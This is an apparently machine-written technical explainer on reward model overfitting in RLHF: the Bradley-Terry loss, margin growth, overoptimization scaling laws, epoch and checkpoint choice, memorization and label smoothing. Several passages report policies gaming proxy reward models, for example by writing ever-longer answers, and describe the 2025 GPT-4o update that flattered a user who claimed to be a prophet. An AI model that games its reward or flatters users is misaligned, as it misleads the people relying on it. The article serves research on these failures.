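# Early stopping, ensembling and regularization against reward model overfitting

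## What a reward model is and how it overfits

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to track how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a group of methods for turning a text predictor into a useful assistant. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so people compare answers and the reward model learns from their comparisons. Developers then use its scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to select from the policy's answers.

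Reward models fail in two main ways. They can memorize the comparisons they were trained on, and they can give misleading scores to answers unlike any in the training data. Researchers have tried to limit these problems by stopping training early, softening the labels, penalizing large scores, averaging the weights of several models, or combining the scores of several models in an ensemble. To understand most of these remedies, one must first know the loss used to train the model.

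### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one that somebody preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

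That label carries little information. The user may have liked the name, the caveat or the fuller sentence, and the reward model has to infer which from thousands of other pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point with a pair of medical answers, where one label cannot determine how much the rater valued caution relative to brevity, so the score remains underdetermined wherever data are sparse.

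To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small linear layer that turns the final internal representation into a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The standard recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a judge prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

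P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, maps any number to a probability. The score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one is the margin, m. A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 to 73%, and a margin of 4 to 98%. Training maximizes the probability of the labels that people actually gave, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

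loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives both forms, and code for reward models uses either.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Zhao proves that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no probability. A score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another therefore don't show which answer is better. Liu and colleagues add that training only the last layer, with the network's internal features fixed, is logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. Statisticians know a great deal about logistic regression, including how it fails.

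### Two ways to use the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy's weights.

The other use is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights so that its responses score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

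objective = average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from sensible text and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Best-of-n sampling moves the distribution of answers too, and here the divergence has a closed form, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used to measure how hard they were optimizing:

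KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Measured with natural logarithms, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting model is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Best-of-n therefore stays fairly close to the starting model even with very many samples. Reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence for a comparable gain, so developers can infer little about one method from a KL figure for the other.

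### Why margins keep growing

The loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the model ranks the pair correctly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists values of 0.313 at a margin of 1 and 0.049 at a margin of 3 in a comparison of loss functions. At a margin of 4, the loss is 0.018. It approaches zero but never reaches it. The slope of the loss is −σ(−m), which is negative for every finite margin m, so widening the margin always lowers the loss.

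Even after a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles every margin and lowers the training loss again, without changing which response it ranks first. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if some set of weights lets a linear model classify all the training data correctly, no finite weights minimize the logistic loss. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without bound, like the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss falls in proportion to one over the number of steps.

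Their theorem covers linear predictors and, in a restricted setting, one layer of a deep network. It does not cover a reward model that trains all its layers, though the argument from the slope still applies there. The same paper also shows that while the weights grow, their direction keeps turning slowly toward the separator with the widest margin. This can improve predictions even as validation loss (the loss on comparisons from the same source, kept out of training) rises, so a rising validation loss does not prove that the ranking has got worse.

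A small calculation shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and, for simplicity, that its margins are all the same size, positive on the pairs it ranks correctly and negative on the rest.

| Size of every margin | Loss on a correct pair | Loss on a wrong pair | Mean held-out loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.61 | 70% |
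| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.73 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.95 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 1.22 | 70% |

The loss doubles between the first row and the last, while accuracy stays the same. A model that has learned nothing and gives every pair a margin of zero has a loss of 0.69, and this model does worse than that once its margins pass about 1.8. At 70% accuracy, the lowest possible loss comes at a margin of about 0.85, where the sigmoid equals 0.70 and the model's confidence matches its accuracy. On training pairs that the model ranks perfectly, increasing the margin from 1 to 4 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.02, so a developer who watches only the training loss sees steady improvement.

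Scaling up all of a reward model's scores by the same factor doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, because the same response still has the highest score. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every score by four has the same effect as cutting the penalty coefficient β to a quarter, so the policy drifts further before the penalty stops it.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

In real training the stretching is uneven, which does more harm. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reduce the problem to three possible answers with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first answer with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The thousand labels disagree often enough to keep the fitted margin near its true value. The single comparison has only one label, so the loss drives that margin toward infinity in favor of whichever answer won. The third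 answer wins that comparison 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. When it does, the fitted model ranks it first by a margin that grows without limit, even though its true score is 0.

This is overfitting, in which the model fits its training comparisons in ways that do not carry over to other comparisons from the same source. The same paper reports overfitting in neural networks, where the loss of reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to rise on unseen pairs after one or two epochs (full passes through the data).

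Overoptimization happens later, when a policy keeps raising its score after true quality has stopped improving or started to fall. One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. When a user told the model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", it congratulated them. OpenAI shipped the update on 25 April and withdrew it on 28 April. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture by Lambert that draws on OpenAI's account, traces the failure to a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, that signal outweighed the others. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. More held-out ratings would probably not have helped, because a reward model can predict those ratings very accurately and still be a poor guide to what is good for the user.

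Lambert distinguishes overfitting, a gap between two splits of data on the same task, from overoptimization, which comes from a metric that was never quite right. The distinction works well as a definition, but it separates the causes a little too neatly, since overfitting can produce overoptimization. In the three-answer example, a policy that maximizes the fitted score will choose the worthless answer whenever the stray label was wrong. Lambert's textbook also lists overfitting of the reward model among the sources of overoptimization.

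A 2022 experiment at the AI company Anthropic provides evidence of this at scale. Researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. Lambert recounts that the policy's gains stopped carrying over to the other model at about 150,000 training samples. Both halves came from the same source, so a badly chosen target cannot explain the gap between the two models' scores. Some of the flaws the policy had learned to exploit were peculiar to one reward model. Better training might remove those flaws, but it cannot fix labels that reward the wrong thing.

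Terminology varies across papers. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), for example, uses "over-optimization" for the margin growth described above, in which preference probabilities move toward 1 as the reward model trains.

### Three grades of test data

Whether a reward model generalizes depends on the data used to test it. The easiest test uses held-out pairs, where the source of the prompts, the annotators and the models that wrote the responses are the same as in the training data. A harder test changes one or more of these, for example by using prompts on another subject, a different group of raters, or responses from a model that did not exist when the training data were collected.

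The hardest test uses responses from an optimized policy, which differ from the training data because the reward model's own errors helped select them. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Held-out pairs will not expose the mistake, since longer answers are better there too. A policy optimized to raise its score will write longer and longer answers, past the point where extra length improves them. Data from new sources and optimized responses are both out-of-distribution, but a good result on new sources does not guarantee one on optimized responses.

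### Measuring the damage with a gold reward model

Testing on optimized responses requires new judgments of quality at every stage of optimization, and human judgments are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this expense by simulating the human judge. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized policies against the proxies alone and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

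The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and separate constants α and β for each method (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty), these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, meaning that the gold score fell less as optimization against them increased. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL. In this setup, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable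 at a given divergence and acted much like early stopping, though the paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

The fall in quality shows that the proxy score is not simply the gold score plus well-behaved random noise. If it were, some of the selection would act on the noise, so quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never drop. The paper attributes most of the fall to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. It also reports weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss were equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data.

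These were GPT-3-era models, and the gold model was itself a reward model from the same family as its proxies. The experiment therefore could not have shown failures like GPT-4o's, in which the labels themselves miss what people need. The basic pattern has held up since. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar degradation in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

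### What the 2026 reexamination changes

The 2022 work left a gap on the question that a developer with a labelling budget most wants answered. More comparisons gave better gold scores, and below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance, but the authors found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

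√(min(log M, K))

Suppose the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M draws lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, so no training method can gain more than that from the data. A policy that may move only K nats from its starting point can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The lower of these two limits caps the gain. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the limit from the data is the lower one, and further optimization can only do harm.

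They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for one pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts absent from training, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M fitted the results with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for the square root of M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than its square root did. The experiments are convincing evidence of slow, logarithmic growth, but support for the exact square root comes more from the theory and from the larger proxies, where statistical tests favored it.

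This means that extra data of the same kind helps a reward model less than one might expect. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The safe amount of optimization should also grow with the logarithm of the dataset size, so a value from another project can't simply be reused. The theory can't be used to calculate this amount, because the full formula also depends on the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which nobody can measure directly.

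The law still fit well when the labels were noisy. Sampling the labels from the Bradley-Terry model reversed 33.6% of them, and the fit stayed at about 0.95 or above. But the labels still came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Instead, they reweighted responses that the starting policy had already generated. This approximates the ideal result of KL-penalized training, but it cannot produce the strange new text that a trained policy sometimes generates.

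## How many epochs to train and which checkpoint to keep

Developers long trained reward models for a single epoch because they believed that more would cause overfitting. The best-known evidence for this rule comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022 by training it on human feedback. Later experiments found that a second epoch can help, but this depends heavily on the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and on whether one measures loss or accuracy.

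### The one-epoch rule

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch on human rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. With 64 prompts per batch, this took roughly 500 updates. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but "multiple epochs quickly overfit the model to the training data" and clearly worsened the validation loss.

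For "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Part of the reason is that each of the nine responses belongs to eight pairs, so the model could train on the same response in up to eight separate updates, making one epoch over the pairs more like eight epochs over the responses.

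The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. The model then processes each response once, and all the comparisons from the prompt contribute to a single update. This stopped the model from overfitting during the first epoch, greatly improved validation accuracy and loss, and saved computation.

How often a model sees each response in one epoch depends on the dataset. With one pair per prompt, it sees each response once. With rankings, or when one response is reused in many pairs, it can see the same response several times, so developers with such data should count these repeats before using someone else's epoch count.

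### Training until accuracy stops rising

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead trained reward models until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising. They used three datasets: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and dialogues with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). Training usually took one or two epochs, though some altered versions of the datasets needed longer. They mention that in a separate analysis, held-out accuracy had not fallen significantly after five epochs.

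This is compatible with the InstructGPT result, because held-out loss can rise while accuracy stays flat, but the evidence is fairly thin. The WebGPT evaluation set had about 1,600 pairs, and the standard reward model ranked 61.5% of them correctly, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. A drop of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed. The accuracies in the paper also come from the same evaluation sets used to decide when to stop training, so they may be slightly inflated.

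In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, test accuracy dropped with further training on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, but did not drop significantly on a dataset of summaries. How long training can continue before accuracy falls seems to depend on the data.

Singhal and colleagues also used the five-epoch runs to examine what the models had learned, averaging the margin on each training pair over the second to fifth epochs. Most averages were near zero, meaning the model barely distinguished the two answers. When it was confident, it mostly scored the longer answer higher. The preferred answer was more often the longer one in groups of pairs with larger average margins, and nearly all the confident mistakes were on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer. A reward model's accuracy can therefore hold steady for five epochs while the model relies on length throughout.

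### The RewardBench 2 experiments

The largest public comparison of epoch counts is in Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), *RewardBench 2*. They trained 120 reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the base model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of epochs (one to three). They scored the models on a new benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions people had asked chatbots. On most of the benchmark, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25%.

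An initial sweep varied only the number of epochs in each of five setups. In the table, "Tulu" refers to both an open 8-billion-parameter model and a set of 270,000 preference pairs labeled by GPT-4o. Skywork is a curated set of 80,000 pairs, and Qwen is a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu pairs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
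| Tulu, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu pairs | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two epochs gave the best average in four of the five setups, and three epochs was never best. At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch made the results worse.

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Elsewhere in the paper, two reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, and another such pair scored 72.9 and 71.9, so repeating a run can apparently change the score by about a point. The second epoch's gains of 0.3 points for Qwen and 1.1 for the Skywork data are therefore weak evidence that a second epoch helps. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points for Tulu at the two lower learning rates are probably real, and so is the steady decline at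 the highest rate.

After this sweep, Malik and colleagues dropped three-epoch training and ran the remaining experiments with one or two epochs. They report that eight of the eighteen best models had trained for two epochs. The eighteen are the best models for each combination of base model and training data, not the top scorers among the 120, and were chosen by benchmark score across learning rates, epoch counts and random seeds. If a second epoch made no difference and half the candidates had received one, about nine of the eighteen would be two-epoch models by chance. The result is therefore good evidence against a general ban on second epochs but weak evidence that they help.

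The sweep is more informative, since only the epoch count changes along each row. But a second epoch both repeats every pair and doubles the number of updates. Separating these effects would require comparing two epochs on half the pairs with one epoch on all of them. Malik and colleagues found that reward models got worse when trained on only part of either dataset and improved when trained on the two full datasets combined. A developer who can get new pairs should probably use those before repeating old ones.

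The benchmark also differs from InstructGPT's validation loss in that its prompts come from a new source and most of its score depends only on which answer ranks first. A model could therefore become badly overconfident in its second epoch and still improve its score. One part of the benchmark, called Ties, also considers the size of the margins. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among right ones. With the Tulu model and data at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the Ties score rose from 51.7 to 56.1 to 58.2 over three epochs. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, it fell from 40.3 to 31.1. So longer training does not always spoil the margins, and some of the reward models trained for several epochs also produced good policies.

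### Learning rate and dataset size as rival explanations

Differences in learning rate may explain much of the disagreement about epochs. The learning rate times the number of epochs is a crude measure of how much a model has been trained, because the size of each update is roughly proportional to the learning rate with Adam, a widely used optimizer that Ouyang and colleagues used. The nine runs with the Tulu model and Tulu pairs form a fairly smooth curve when sorted by this product.

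| Learning rate × epochs, in millionths | How the run got there | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 epoch at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 |
| 2 | 2 epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.1 |
| 3 | 3 epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 |
| 3 | 1 epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 |
| 6 | 2 epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.5 |
| 9 | 3 epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 61.9 |
| 20 | 1 epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 |
| 40 | 2 epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 52.9 |
| 60 | 3 epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 49.8 |

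The score rises until the product of the learning rate and the number of epochs reaches about 6, then falls. The two runs with a product of 3 scored the same, though one used three epochs at a low learning rate and the other used one epoch at a higher rate. The right number of epochs therefore depends on the learning rate, and a single epoch is already the limit at the highest rate tested but too few at the lowest.

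These are nine single runs on one model and one dataset, so they can't be used to predict where the peak will fall in other projects, where the batch size and data will differ. A high learning rate may also do separate damage, for example by overwriting useful features from pretraining in the first few hundred updates. The table can't distinguish that from the effect of too much training overall. Still, the results are a good reason to tune the learning rate and the epoch count together. InstructGPT found that the learning rate hardly mattered, but it only tested changes of up to 50%, whereas the rates here differ by a factor of twenty.

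The effect of dataset size is harder to assess. In the sweep, both Skywork, with 80,000 pairs, and Tulu, with 270,000, gave the best results at two epochs, although the differences for Skywork are within the noise. If only the number of updates mattered, a model trained on Skywork would need more than three times as many epochs to peak as one trained on Tulu. Repeating data may therefore do harm beyond the effect of the number of updates, but a single row of a table is not enough evidence to settle this.

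### What a single gradient step does

Zhu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why stopping early might help. In their simplified setting every answer has its own score, free to move independently, and all scores start out equal. At that point every margin is zero and the sigmoid of every margin is one half. Each comparison therefore pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount. They prove that after one gradient step on all the data,

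r(a) − r(b) = α × [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)]

where α is the step size, with constant factors absorbed into it. An answer's score after one step is simply its wins minus its losses.

Suppose answer A beats answer C in 60 of 100 comparisons, and answer B is compared with C once and wins. Fitting the data fully puts A above C by log(60/40), or about 0.41, which is a sensible estimate, but it sends B's score to infinity because B won its only comparison. After a single step, the scores are 20α for A, α for B and −21α for C. A now ranks above B, the reverse of the order under full fitting, because one comparison can move a score by only α.

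In this example, a step size that puts A about 0.2 above C after the first step gives only half the correct margin, so a single step underfits. After five steps A is 0.40 above C, which is almost exactly right, and B is 0.23 above C. From then on A hardly moves while B keeps rising, and B overtakes A after a little over 30 steps. Between steps 5 and 30, the model has learned what it can from the hundred comparisons, and the single comparison has not yet pushed B above A. Early stopping works by ending training in that interval. It only delays B's rise, and a larger step size would make the interval earlier and shorter.

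The one-step rule also has a weakness, since it rewards answers for being compared often. If a fourth answer beat C in all 15 of its comparisons, it would score +15 and rank below A, which lost 40 times, even though most people would judge the fourth answer better.

A neural reward model also differs greatly from the model in the theorem. It has no separate score for each answer, so changing its weights to fit one pair changes its scores on many others. Something like B's problem probably arises for rare features of answers, such as an unusual format that happened to win twice, but the theorem does not cover that case. One epoch is also different from one step, and InstructGPT's single epoch contained about 500 steps. The theorem explains why less training can favor well-supported preferences over rare ones, but a developer cannot use it to choose between one epoch and two.

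### What reward models memorize

A rising validation loss shows that a model is overfitting without showing which pairs it has memorized. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined this directly with a measure called counterfactual memorization. For each preference pair it is

the average probability of the correct label when the pair was in the training data − the average probability when it was held out

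If models trained on a pair give the correct label a probability of 95%, and models trained without it give 60%, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 0.35. If the models trained without it give 93%, the pair's counterfactual memorization is only 0.02, and the models could have got the pair right from general rules.

To compute this, Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. They kept all of a user's pairs together so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one conversation and apply them to another. The two datasets were PRISM, with 57,900 pairs and responses from 21 chatbots, and the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs whose responses all came from one model.

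The models ranked most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them, so these pairs needed little memorizing. To find out how the rest differed, the researchers described each response with 84 features, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone. They added information about the users and the responding models, then tested which features predicted the two probabilities.

The gap between people's ratings of the two responses was one of the strongest predictors. When the gap was large, the reward models became very confident about the pair after training on it. When the same pair was held out, the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They argue that an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize only close or controversial ones. The models instead memorized easy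 pairs, where they could keep lowering the loss by widening the margin.

For PRISM, the training objective included the users' rating gap, so some extra confidence on those pairs is to be expected. Community Alignment showed the same pattern, and its result is cleaner because the researchers estimated the gap from other users' annotations and did not give it to the model. The "easy" pairs were easy for people, but when held out, they were hardly any easier for the models than the rest.

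The models also memorized facts about how the data had been collected. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which chatbot had written each response. In Community Alignment, the models did noticeably worse on unseen pairs from a group of less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The models also tended to favor long, compliant answers on unseen pairs, so when people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models often got the pair right only after training on it.

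Validation accuracy can be a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep when the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data, because they contain the same chatbots and the same kinds of users. As a reward model learns to recognize a popular chatbot's style, its accuracy on these pairs will keep rising. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on users or response models that are absent from the training data.

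Their experiment agrees with InstructGPT on the number of epochs, since validation loss and accuracy were both best after one. They trained for three anyway to study memorization past that point. They did not compare memorization after one epoch and after three, so the study cannot show when memorization begins. The main models were also small, with 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted only a set of added weights, equal to about 2% of that number. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, with slightly more memorization. Earlier work that they review suggests that training all the weights would increase memorization further.

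### Why other training stages follow different rules

Findings about epochs from other stages of training don't carry over to reward models. For example, before any reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by their contractors. The validation loss of these models began to rise after one epoch, as it did for the reward model. Yet they trained for 16 epochs, because the answers kept improving according to both the reward model and human raters. They chose the final checkpoints by reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. People can directly judge the text a model writes, but a reward model outputs only scores, so the equivalent test is to optimize against those scores and have people judge the result, which takes much more work.

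Direct preference optimization (DPO) looks like a closer match, since it trains the policy on preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The difference is in what plays the part of the score:

score of y = β × log(policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y)

DPO widens the margin between preferred and rejected answers by changing the probabilities the policy assigns to them. Each additional epoch therefore moves the policy further from the starting model, so choosing when to stop also decides how strongly to optimize. With a separate reward model, a developer can make these two decisions independently, for example by training the reward model for two epochs and then optimizing a policy against it only lightly. If a DPO run gets worse after a certain point, the cause may be overfitting, overoptimization or both, so a good stopping point for DPO is weak evidence about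 how long to train a reward model.

Singhal and colleagues also found that policies trained with DPO ranked held-out pairs less accurately than ordinary reward models on all three of their datasets. The DPO policies' accuracy was 78% on RLCD, 62% on Stack Exchange and 57% on WebGPT, compared with 80%, 70% and 62% for the reward models.

### Choosing a checkpoint in practice

The evidence supports treating one epoch as a starting point and using validation results to adjust it. For those results to be reliable, all pairs from a prompt should go into the same split. If a contractor ranks four responses and one of the six resulting pairs lands in the validation set, the other five imply its answer in half of all cases. For example, if the held-out pair is A against C, a model that has seen A beat B and B beat C has in effect seen the answer. Memorization then looks like generalization, and the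 validation curve keeps improving for too long.

Splitting by user is stricter. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, so no user had prompts in both the training set and the validation or test set. In a separate experiment, they held out groups of labelers, and the reward models predicted the preferences of held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose data was used in training. A developer who expects new users or new response models should also hold out some users or response models, and keep a final test set that is not used to choose the checkpoint.

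It helps to save and evaluate the model many times per epoch, because checking only at the end of each epoch would miss a peak halfway through the first or second. Zhu and colleagues saved and evaluated theirs every 100 steps, or every 12,800 pairs at their batch size. Recording the log loss (the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs), the accuracy, and the average size of the margins each time, with separate averages for correct and incorrect pairs, helps to tell different problems apart.

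| Held-out log loss | Held-out accuracy | Margins | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Rising | Growing slowly | The model is still learning | Continue |
| Rising | Flat | Growing on wrong pairs too | Overconfidence, with little change in ranking | Rescale the scores or use an earlier checkpoint |
| Rising | Falling | Growing | The ranking is getting worse | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
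| Near 0.69 | Near 50% | Near zero | The model has learned very little | Check the labels and try a higher learning rate |

The best metric for choosing a checkpoint depends on how the scores will be used. Best-of-n sampling needs only the order of the answers to each prompt, so accuracy is a good choice, and accuracy at picking the best of several answers is better because it resembles the actual task. In reinforcement learning, the size of the margins affects how strongly the policy is updated, so log loss and margin size matter too. They also matter when a developer reads the scores as probabilities, for example to discard pairs whose labels look doubtful.

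When overconfidence is the only problem, it is easy to correct by dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen to give the lowest log loss on the validation set. For the earlier example of a model with 70% accuracy and margins of 4, dividing the scores by 4.7 lowers the held-out loss from 1.22 to 0.61 and leaves every ranking unchanged. Comparing checkpoints after this correction shows whether a later one ranks answers worse or is only overconfident. However, a single constant cannot correct uneven stretching, so in the example with answers A, B and C, B would still score highest.

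Small differences between checkpoints may be noise, especially after comparing dozens of them on the same validation set. A common convention in statistics is to choose the simplest model whose result is within one standard error of the best. For checkpoints, that means choosing the earliest one within that range, since it has had less time to memorize the training data. A developer can average the weights of several good checkpoints instead of picking one.

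A checkpoint saved partway through a run will often look worse than the final checkpoint of a run planned to end at that point, because many runs lower the learning rate gradually. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, used a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of the initial rate. In a three-epoch run with that schedule, the learning rate is still about 78% of its initial value after the first epoch, so the checkpoint saved there has not had the small updates that a one-epoch run makes near its end. Once the curves suggest a good stopping point, it is best to train again with a schedule that ends there, trying two or three learning rates.

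Even a well-chosen checkpoint can fail once a policy optimizes against it. Zhu and colleagues kept the reward model with the lowest loss on a large validation set. When they trained a policy against it with PPO, the true reward, as measured by a larger model, still began to fall within a few thousand steps.

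## Label smoothing and other treatments of noisy labels

Early stopping limits how closely a reward model fits its labels, but it does nothing about the many labels that are wrong or doubtful. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and of 72.6% among InstructGPT's labelers. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes that all raters made at the same rate, these figures would imply error rates of about 25% and 16%. But raters also disagree for other reasons, and a treatment that suits one cause of disagreement can do harm when the cause is different.

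### Errors, near ties and real disagreement

In a random error, one label is right but the dataset contains the other, perhaps because the rater misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. The ideal treatment is to reverse the label.

In a near tie, the two answers are about equally good, so the label is close to a coin flip. In one pair from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a user wants help planning an outdoor running routine. Both answers only ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind, so the ideal target is 50%.

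Real disagreement arises when people want different things. If one rater values caution and another a direct answer, each label is correct for the person who gave it. The ideal target for a single shared reward model is then the share of people who prefer each answer.

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some of this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes its assumptions about raters. Every answer has one true value, and each rater adds a personal bias to it and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. But the spread of biases must be the same for every pair. A 60:40 split over a matter of taste, even if 40% of people strongly dislike the winner, therefore produces the same margin, 0.41,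 as a 60:40 split between two nearly identical answers.

### The smoothed loss

Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a softer target. With a smoothing rate of ε, the preferred response has a target probability of 1 − ε instead of 1:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The slope of this loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − (1 − ε). It is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, which happens at

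m = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

The target margin is 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 1.10 at ε = 0.25. Training moves each margin toward the target, so margins no longer grow without bound.

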